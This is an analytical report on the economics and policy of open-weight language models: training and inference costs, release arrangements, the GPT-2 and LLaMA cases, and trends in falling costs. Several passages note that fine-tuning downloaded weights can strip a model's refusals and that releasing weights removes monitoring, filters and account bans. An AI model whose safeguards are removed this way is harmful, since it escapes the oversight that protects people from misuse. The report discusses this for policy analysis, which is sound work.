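# Whether capable language models will run on personal devices, and whether their open release should be restricted

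## Model weights, open release and the two kinds of cost

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time, using patterns it has learned from examples. This learning produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units, and together they determine how the program responds to any input. Running the model requires the weights, a fairly short piece of code and suitable hardware. GPT-2, which the company OpenAI trained in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 3 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

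Because the weights file is so easy to copy, people argue about two questions that are easily confused. One is whether capable models will end up on ordinary people's phones and computers. The other is whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models.

### Paying once and paying every time

Training begins with weights that are more or less random. The model predicts the next token (a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word), an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that prediction slightly better, and the process repeats an enormous number of times. Meta trained the larger versions of its LLaMA model on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations,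 puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The most computationally intensive stage alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Running the trained model is called inference. The weights no longer change, but the hardware has to compute with them again for every token the model produces, so the cost grows with use. Models that reason step by step before answering cost more to run because the intermediate steps are tokens too.

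If training a model costs T and inference costs c per token, then a model that produces N tokens over its lifetime costs T/N + c per token. Suppose T is $300 million and c is $1 per million tokens. After 100 trillion tokens, the developer has spent an average of $4 per million, of which $3 is training. After ten times as many tokens, the average falls to $1.30, of which 30 cents is training. Someone who downloads the weights pays for the hardware and electricity needed for inference, but not for training. The developer has to pay T again for each new model if it wants its models to remain among the most capable.

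Later developers can build cheaply on training that someone else has paid for, using fine-tuning or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which can give it a new skill or change what it refuses to do. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. The stronger model can be closed, since distillation needs only its outputs.

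Memory is the main obstacle to running a capable model on a personal device. A personal device here means hardware that one person buys and keeps: a phone, a laptop, or a desktop with a single gaming card. Workstations with several cards or very large memories are a more expensive class. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each weight in fewer bits, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate. The 65 billion weights of the largest LLaMA take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 33 gigabytes at 4 bits. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights, called the active parameters, for each token. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them at a time. This reduces arithmetic, which saves time and electricity, but the machine still has to keep all 671 billion weights available, which is a lot for a personal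 device.

### From closed service to open source

A model can be partly open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from closed systems that outsiders may not know exist to open systems whose every component is public. Most of the dispute over release concerns five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What an outsider gets | What the developer keeps | Example |
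| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed service | Answers through an app or a programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning on the provider's machines | The weights and control of every request | GPT-5, Claude 4 |
| Vetted access | The weights, once the developer approves an application | A list of recipients and an agreement with each | LLaMA in February 2023 |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with legal conditions on their use | A right to go to court | Llama 4 |
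| Open weights, free licence | The weights, with almost no conditions | Very little | DeepSeek R1 |
| Full open source | Weights, code, and training data or a detailed account of it | Very little | GPT-J |

The safeguards in the middle rows are weaker than they look. Vetting depends on every recipient keeping the file private. Solaiman judged it unreliable as a technical barrier because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this. Vetting still makes access somewhat harder. A restrictive licence depends on the courts and on the developer finding out about breaches. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

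Most models that people call open source belong in the third or fourth row. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer provide the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may describe data that it cannot lawfully share instead of releasing it. Classifications of the same model can still differ. Solaiman looks at which components are available and counts BLOOM, a language model that a community of more than 1,000 researchers built in public, as fully open, whereas Bengio and colleagues place it one step lower because its licence restricts some uses.

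The lack of training data in an open-weight release makes it harder for scientists to learn why a model behaves as it does, but it hardly affects people who want to run the model or remove its refusals. The debate about danger is therefore mostly about the weights.

### What changes hands with the file

A customer of a closed service sends text and receives text. Someone who has the weights can examine them and trace how the model arrives at an answer, which some safety research requires. They can also fine-tune the model for a minority language or for taking medical notes, and run it without an internet connection so confidential records stay on site. No provider can raise the price or retire the version they rely on.

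The developer gives up a corresponding set of powers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises structured access, in which the provider keeps an interface between the user and the model to enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Most safeguards against harmful use, including filters, monitoring and account bans, rely on that interface. The model's trained tendency to refuse remains when the weights are released, but fine-tuning can undo it.

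*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer loses by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer see patterns of abuse, trace a particular misuse to its source, or ensure that generated text or images carry a watermark. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users of the old one have to choose to switch. The list deserves some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework is Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the open-weight GLM models and has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the losses.

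Open release is also irreversible, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still release it later. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users. Removal does little to stop a determined person who already has a copy or knows someone who does.

### From GPT-2 to the Chinese models of 2026

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full weights because of the risk of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, and said that holding back would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a version with 345 million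 weights and sharing the two largest versions with selected partners. By the time the full model came out, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated it, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated it that August.

OpenAI released the full weights nine months after announcing GPT-2. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but it warned that it could not be aware of every threat and that misuse would become more likely as models grew more reliable. Both sides of the later argument can cite this case. The feared harms had not appeared, and withholding the weights had not stopped others from replicating the model. But GPT-2 was weak by later standards and cheap to retrain. Graduate students cannot repeat a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so far more now depends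 on whether the owner of the weights publishes them or loses control of them.

Meta lost control of a set of model weights in 2023. On 24 February it announced LLaMA in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights, under a noncommercial licence, and said it would approve researchers' applications for access case by case. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the outlet that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

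In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling the leak predictable and asking whether the company had considered offering researchers access through an interface instead (US Senate, 2023). They also conceded that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field. Meta had already told reporters that it would not give up open research (Fortune, 2023), and it released later Llama models for anyone to download. LLaMA also mattered for the hardware question. According to a passage of Meta's paper highlighted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics processor.

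By the middle of the decade, Chinese developers had taken much of the lead in open models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it performed about as well as o1, then OpenAI's reasoning model, on a number of benchmarks. That August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but Chinese developers still supplied many of the strongest downloadable models, including Alibaba's Qwen series and Z.AI's GLM. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on an index of hacking ability in October 2026, and open models were an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first part of that year.

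### Will capability spread, and should anyone limit it?

Whether capable models will reach personal devices is a question of prediction, and the answer depends on how fast costs fall, how much memory a phone or laptop will have, and whether anyone keeps publishing good weights. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which also requires the resources and skill to use it. If a model can run only in a data centre, most people who might download its weights could not use them.

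People who make the same prediction about language models on personal devices disagree about whether their release should be limited. Among those who expect near-frontier models on every laptop before long, some conclude that limits are futile and that defenders should have the same tools as attackers. Others reason that nobody can recall a program from a million laptops, so control is possible only before publication. Still others would settle for a delay of some months, provided that hospitals, software companies and governments used it to prepare.

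People also draw different conclusions from the opposite prediction, that the best models will continue to need a data centre. Fewer people could then misuse them, which weakens the case for restriction. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But restriction would also be easier to carry out, because a government can supervise a modest number of companies with large computers far more easily than everyone with a gaming graphics card.

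Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. A release adds little if an equally capable model is already free to download, but it may add a lot if it is the first of its kind. This concept ties prediction to policy most closely, because judging a release requires knowing how far capability has already spread. It also requires deciding how much added risk is acceptable and what the benefits are worth, which cost curves can't determine. Bengio and colleagues point out that judging releases one at a time can mislead, because each can look harmless next to the one before while the total risk climbs.

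Decisions about open release also affect which models people can run on their own devices. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. That finding is based on models whose developers chose to publish them. If those developers stopped, because of a law or for commercial reasons, people could still buy faster laptops, but new weights would have to come from leaks, theft or someone else paying to train a model. The forecast that everyone will soon have such a model depends on continued publication, so it cannot by itself prove that restricting publication would make no difference.

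## Why capability might spread cheaply once training is paid for, and why the best might stay in data centres

The argument that capable models will spread has four premises.

1. Training is a fixed cost, however many people use the result.
2. Copying the weights costs almost nothing.
3. The cost of running a model of a given ability keeps falling, because chips improve and developers learn to fit the same ability into smaller models.
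4. The weights need only one source. One publisher, leaker or thief can put them within everyone's reach.

If these premises hold, any ability that some model already has will eventually be cheap for anyone to use. This conclusion covers only existing abilities, so it does not settle who will have the best model at any given time.

Hardly anyone disputes the premises about training and copying. Running costs have fallen for years, though the decline could slow. The claim that one source is enough is the least certain, because it depends on what companies, employees and spies will do.

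That claim is easy to believe for abilities some months behind the frontier, because several companies publish weights at that level and only one of them needs to keep doing so. At the frontier, a handful of companies hold the weights and have commercial reasons to guard them. Publishers also change their minds. Meta championed open models in 2024 and was backing away from them by 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

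### What a downloader saves

If a developer spends $500 million on a training run and sells a thousand trillion tokens, training adds 50 cents to the price of each million tokens. Someone who downloads the weights doesn't pay that 50 cents, and neither does a company that hosts the downloaded model for others.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. At that rate, it would process a thousand trillion in less than 25 days. A developer with that much traffic for a single model could recover the cost of its training run within a month.

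The 50-cent markup therefore matters less than the $500 million training cost. A hospital that uses a billion tokens a year would save only $500 a year by avoiding the markup, but having the weights gives it a model it could never have trained itself.

The example understates the developer's costs because it counts only the final training run. Epoch AI reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments rather than final training runs. If the final run were a fifth of the total, the developer would have to add $2.50 per million tokens to break even. A developer that gives its weights away has to recover that money somewhere else, which is one reason the supply of free weights may not last.

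### Cheaper training helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept that costs fall but still expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead. They treat a model's performance as a function of spending on the computing power used to train it. Better chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same arithmetic. Both improvements raise performance at every level of spending. This has two results.

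The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach each year, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, whether that budget is large or small. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual, all waiting for "Capability X". The company gets it first, then the firm, and finally the individual. By then the company has moved on to abilities that the individual can't yet afford.

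Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls tenfold every two years. A university group that spends $1 million on training would then reach in 2032 the level that a company spending $1 billion reached in 2026. If both keep their spending constant, the company stays six years ahead. If the company instead raises its spending tenfold every two years while the group's stays the same, the group reaches the company's 2028 level in 2036, eight years later.

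This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop each assumption. Leaders have raised their budgets much faster than others, which widens their lead. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also widen their lead by keeping improvements to themselves. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4.

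Capability spreads faster if we drop the assumption that each group trains its own models. The university group can skip its six-year wait by downloading weights that a richer developer has published, and in early 2026 such weights trailed the frontier by an average of about four months. If every publisher stopped, the access effect would still spread capability, but over years instead of months, because someone could eventually afford to train an equivalent model from scratch.

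### Whether the leaders run out of room

The performance effect matters less when there is little left to gain. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that language models are heading the same way. Their case for diffusion is the most ambitious because it predicts that the lead itself will shrink.

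They start from an estimated relationship between the arithmetic used in training, C, and a model's loss, L, which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of training can bring the total below 1.7. As C grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so each tenfold increase in computing brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and multiplies spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, better chips and algorithms multiply the value of each dollar by about 3.9 a year. With these figures, the gap in loss peaks at roughly 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, when the leader is spending well over $300 million a year, and to about 0.01 after twenty.

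The mathematics is sound, but a small difference in loss can make a large difference in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues show that the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks that need several correct answers in a row. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and the second only 8%.

Their evidence from real models is also mixed. Models priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens had been catching up with the best models available. When they compared models by number of weights, a rough stand-in for training cost, the data were inconclusive, though the gap seemed to be holding steady or even widening.

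The argument also assumes that models keep learning from the same body of human text. Developers now train them by trial and error on mathematics, programming and other tasks, which lets a model learn things that no one wrote down, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result applies to this kind of training. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, gives some reason to think it doesn't. On that index, the best models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, but the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Index points aren't units of loss, so this doesn't refute the equation, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders are running out of room to improve.

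### Long reasoning and large teams of agents

A reasoning model tends to do better the longer it works on a problem, so two people with identical weights can get very different results if one runs the model for longer. This weakens the diffusion argument, which relies on a downloaded model performing equally well wherever it runs. That was nearly true when models answered immediately.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites an estimate that ten times more computing during use can improve performance as much as three to ten times more during the main stage of training. The gains often flatten after computing during use increases by a few orders of magnitude, though developers keep raising that limit. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

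Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much a model's performance can depend on the hardware available to run it. The program combines a trained network with a search procedure that runs the network thousands of times to look ahead. With the search, it reached a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players, who are rated in the low 3,000s. The network alone scored 3,055. Someone with the weights and very little hardware would have had a professional-level player, but would have needed enough hardware to run the search to beat anyone alive.

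Ord considers a scenario in which training stalls and developers get further improvements by using 100 times more computing power on each request. Stealing or downloading the weights would then be worth much less, because whoever had them would still have to pay nearly the whole cost of using them at scale.

Teams of agents increase that cost further. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and a user can run many of them at once on different parts of a job. Suppose 100 agents each produce 10 million tokens in a day. At $1 per million tokens, that billion tokens costs $1,000, which a company will readily pay for valuable work. A laptop running the same model at 30 tokens a second would need more than a year to generate as many.

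Large developers have an advantage here because the chips that train a frontier model can later run many copies of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the number in the millions, though Ord points out that if each copy needs 100 times more computing to reason, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Everyone else has to compete for the remaining chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

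This argument doesn't apply to someone who needs very good answers to only a few questions, because they can wait or rent hardware for an afternoon. Ord counts some of the most dangerous misuse among these cases. Companies can also spread inference across many sites much more easily than training, so the advantage goes to whoever controls the most chips, even if those chips aren't all in one place.

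A more basic objection is that developers can put the benefits of long reasoning into the weights. They let a model reason at length, then train a new model to give the improved answers directly. DeepMind did this repeatedly with AlphaGo Zero, which is why its network was so strong even without search. If the same method works well for language models, the next downloadable model will be able to do much of what used to require a data centre. Ord thinks the method might work but could also stall quickly. As long as developers can keep doing this, the need for heavy computing only delays the spread of an ability.

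### Models that developers keep to themselves

Even if all four premises are true, the best model can stay out of reach if its developer never releases it and nobody steals it. Some delay between training and release is already normal. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a gap of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5.

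Developers may also have less reason over time to sell their best work. A model that can do AI research is valuable to the company that owns it, and selling access helps competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies will want to reserve their most capable systems for such work. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would sell cheaper models distilled from a stronger, unreleased one, partly so that rivals could not distil the stronger model themselves. That worry is realistic. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies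 accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

If private models speed up research, the companies that own them could use them to extend their lead. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI suggests that companies with this advantage can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing stayed the same. It says the benefit so far may be noticeable, but expects it to become much more important within a few years.

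However, a private model is still a file that can be stolen, and the longer a company relies on a model that nobody else has, the more that file is worth to a thief. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives better protection for model weights as a main reason for delaying Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that outsiders may not know what an unreleased model can do, which would make it hard for them to judge how serious a theft was.

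### Where second best is good enough

How much a lead matters depends on the task. Once a free model can summarise letters or sort photographs well enough, a better one adds little. In a contest, the value comes from beating the other side. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading, where a tiny speed advantage can take the whole profit, and court cases, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. People in these fields would keep paying for the best model even if the second best were free and nearly as good.

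Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observes that the cost of a task falls sharply once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up", and thinks programming is the only area where they may stay close behind.

Scores on Epoch AI's index show the two processes happening together. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 in March 2026. In July Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3. By then Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5. The margins of error are a few points either way, but the pattern is clear enough. A level that only OpenAI had reached in March was free to download about four months later, and the leading model was still about five points ahead.

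The same thing happens more slowly with smaller models. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Two years later Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, scored 131, while the best closed model scored about 143. By then people could run a model with GPT-4's abilities at home, but it was still far behind the best one available.

### What would count against each view

A new open model that matches last year's best closed one doesn't favour either view, since we would expect it under both. An ability that stayed closed for years would be evidence against the diffusion view. For instance, if nobody could download a model as good as Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2028, the assumption that there will always be at least one source would look wrong. It would also be evidence against the diffusion view if the weights were public but the abilities people cared about still required a roomful of chips, and that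 requirement showed no sign of shrinking over the years.

If the leaders lost their lead while still outspending everyone else, that would count heavily against the view that the best models will stay in data centres. The time open models take to catch up is an imperfect measure of that lead. Cloutier and colleagues find that this time has halved with each generation of models since 2022, while Epoch AI found that the average lag grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Even if the lag did halve, the gap in capability might not shrink if the frontier were moving faster. An eight-month lag is a gap of 4 index points when the frontier gains 6 points a year, but a four-month lag is a gap of nearly 5 when it gains 14.

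It would be stronger evidence if people with difficult work stopped paying extra for closed models, but that had not happened by August 2026. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks Cloutier and colleagues chose, and they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it and largely because benchmarks are a poor substitute for real tasks.

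## How fast training and running costs are falling

The largest training runs have become far more expensive, but it costs less each year to train a model to a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's, and to run one at that level. People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper can both be right, because they often mean different costs.

### The largest runs

The reported cost of OpenAI's largest training run grew roughly threefold a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 less than three years later. A frontier run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), which relies on a 2024 study by Cottier and colleagues.

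Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so the best recent figures cover a company's total spending on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include experiments and the cost of serving customers, so the cost of the largest run may have grown more slowly. In a 2026 review of training efficiency, Epoch AI noted that models had improved over the previous year without much increase in the computing used to train them.

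Better algorithms haven't reduced these bills. Epoch AI explains that if AI can easily replace other things a company pays for, a lower price leads the company to buy so much more AI that its total spending rises. For example, if the cost of training halves and companies do three times as much of it, they spend 50% more.

### The cost of catching up

Estimates of how fast costs are falling usually track the number of arithmetic operations a developer needs to match an earlier model, rather than the money spent. The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that this number fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI gives the range of uncertainty as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

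In December 2025 Aaron Scher reached a much higher figure, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, Scher found the least computing any developer had yet needed to reach it, and drew a line through those records over time. Epoch AI reports that the median line falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the scores with better data falls nearly 60-fold a year.

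The difference is enormous after two years. This is what it would cost to reproduce a capability that first cost $100 million:

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million |
| 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million |
| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 |
| 60-fold | $1.7 million | $28,000 |

If the cost falls threefold a year, training such a model will still take a well-funded company, but if it falls 60-fold a year, anyone who can afford a new car could do it. The table holds chip prices constant. If the price of a given amount of computing also fell by 30% a year, the $11 million would become about $5.4 million.

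The estimates disagree partly because the methods count different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have gained a great deal from post-training, which includes teaching a model to reason. Scher's benchmark scores reflect those gains, but the computing figures mostly leave out the post-training that produced them, so recent models seem to have needed somewhat less computing than they did.

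Reasoning also moves costs from training to use. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was about the same and it generated many more tokens for each answer.

A follower can also save computing by learning from a model that already exists. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took 3% of the computing to train, not counting the training of the original. Followers can do this only while there is a stronger model to copy from.

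Finally, Scher's method is sensitive to flukes. If the first model to reach a score was trained unusually inefficiently, the next one makes progress look faster than it was. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computing. If that rate continued for a year, training would become more than 200 million times more efficient, which is implausible.

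The lower estimate is also flawed because it assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too low, or as much as nine times too high. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is that costs fall about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. After two years, the $100 million capability would then cost about $1 million, but it could cost as much as $25 million or as little as $40,000. Tenfold seems a reasonable central figure, but a policy based on it should still make sense if costs fall only threefold a year.

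### Who gets the efficiency gains

Algorithmic progress may not come steadily or benefit everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring how much efficiency was lost. In small runs, the innovations they tested, plus others they found in the literature, explained less than a 100-fold improvement, while Ho and colleagues' work implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023.

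Much of the remaining efficiency gain depends on the size of the training run. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with a modern transformer made training about 6 times more efficient in a tiny experiment and 26 times more efficient in one 30 times larger. Extrapolating this trend to the size of run that developers use in practice gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing in such a run.

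If the pattern holds, developers with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. This weakens the argument in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which assumed that better algorithms would help a $1,000 developer and a frontier company equally. However, small developers also benefit from better training data, including data that stronger models produce. Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the progress.

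### DeepSeek's $6 million

The most famous example of cheap training is DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model. In its technical report, DeepSeek counted about 2.8 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of just under $5.6 million. That figure covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek said it left out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the further training that produced R1.

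This figure covers only DeepSeek's final training run. American companies use most of their computing for experiments, so comparing the figure with their total budgets, as many people did, makes little sense. If DeepSeek's experiments had used four times as much computing as the final run, its computing bill would have been about $28 million.

It is fairer to compare final training runs, and on that basis V3 still used only about a tenth as much computing as Meta's Llama 3, previously the best open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) attributes this to three techniques: a more compact way of storing what the model has already read, a better mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens at once.

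The largest Llama 3 model had come out only five months earlier. Even if training became 60 times more efficient each year, we'd expect about a 5.5-fold saving in five months, not a tenfold one. Either DeepSeek was well ahead of the trend or Meta used more computing power than it needed. Both are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from one pair of models.

A developer that wants to invent such a model must pay for failed experiments on top of the $5.6 million. A competent team that copies the published method can skip many of those experiments, so its cost would be closer to $5.6 million, plus salaries. The cost of copying is usually more relevant to how capability spreads.

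### The price of the same answer

The price of running a model is easier to study than the cost of training one because companies publish their prices. In 2025 Epoch AI collected prices and scores on six benchmarks, found the cheapest model that reached a given score at each date, and fitted a trend to those prices. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 cost 12 cents per million tokens and scored 53%. Across the six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold.

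That study left out reasoning models because of the extra tokens they generate. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for those tokens by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price. In the March 2026 version, which covers April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond and about twelvefold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate was also about fivefold a year on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, but there were so few data points that the cost might not have fallen at all.

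On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI had also found that costs fell faster at higher scores. New abilities therefore seem to become cheap quickly, while the cost of older, already cheap ones falls slowly.

In the newest estimate of this kind, *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023 on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

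*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives an example from the same research. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents per question. In mid-2026, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004, roughly 725 times less. That is a fall of around 90-fold a year, much faster than is typical. Tabarrok adds that closed models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance, and sees this as one reason open models threaten closed developers less than they appear to.

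Two other studies find much slower declines. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a hedonic index, which estimates how price varies with quality across everything on sale, not just the best bargains. Statistical agencies use this method for computers and other products that keep improving. Zhu found that the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with no decline in the last six months. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task, though the data were too thin to test Roodman's figure. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models, and found that prices fell about 70% a year.

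| Study | What it compares | Yearly fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest price per token for a given score, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5- to 10-fold for most |
| Zhang and colleagues | Quality-adjusted price on one marketplace | 3.3-fold |
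| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold |

Studies of the cheapest option are better evidence of how far capability can spread, because someone seeking the lowest price for an ability can ignore overpriced models. These studies also depend more on accurate benchmark scores, since a small model that saw the test questions during training looks like better value than it is. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks that showed signs of this problem, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated price decline became much slower in two of three versions of the calculation.

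Most customers also have to switch models to get the savings. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely changed the price of a closed model after release. The savings came from new models that offered more for a similar price. A hospital that has carefully tested one version and wants to keep it may therefore see no drop in price.

### Chips, algorithms and profit margins

A falling price can reflect better technology or lower profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate the two by looking at open-weight models. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score falls about 4.6-fold a year for open models, compared with 5.3-fold for all models. They estimate that shrinking profit margins account for the difference, a factor of about 1.2.

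They then assume that cheaper hardware cuts costs by 30% a year, a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better algorithms. On the mathematics problems, the algorithmic factor is almost the same, but thinner margins contribute a factor of about 2.5. The figures for margins are shaky because the ranges for open models and for all models overlap heavily, and Epoch AI's 2025 study found no clear evidence of an effect.

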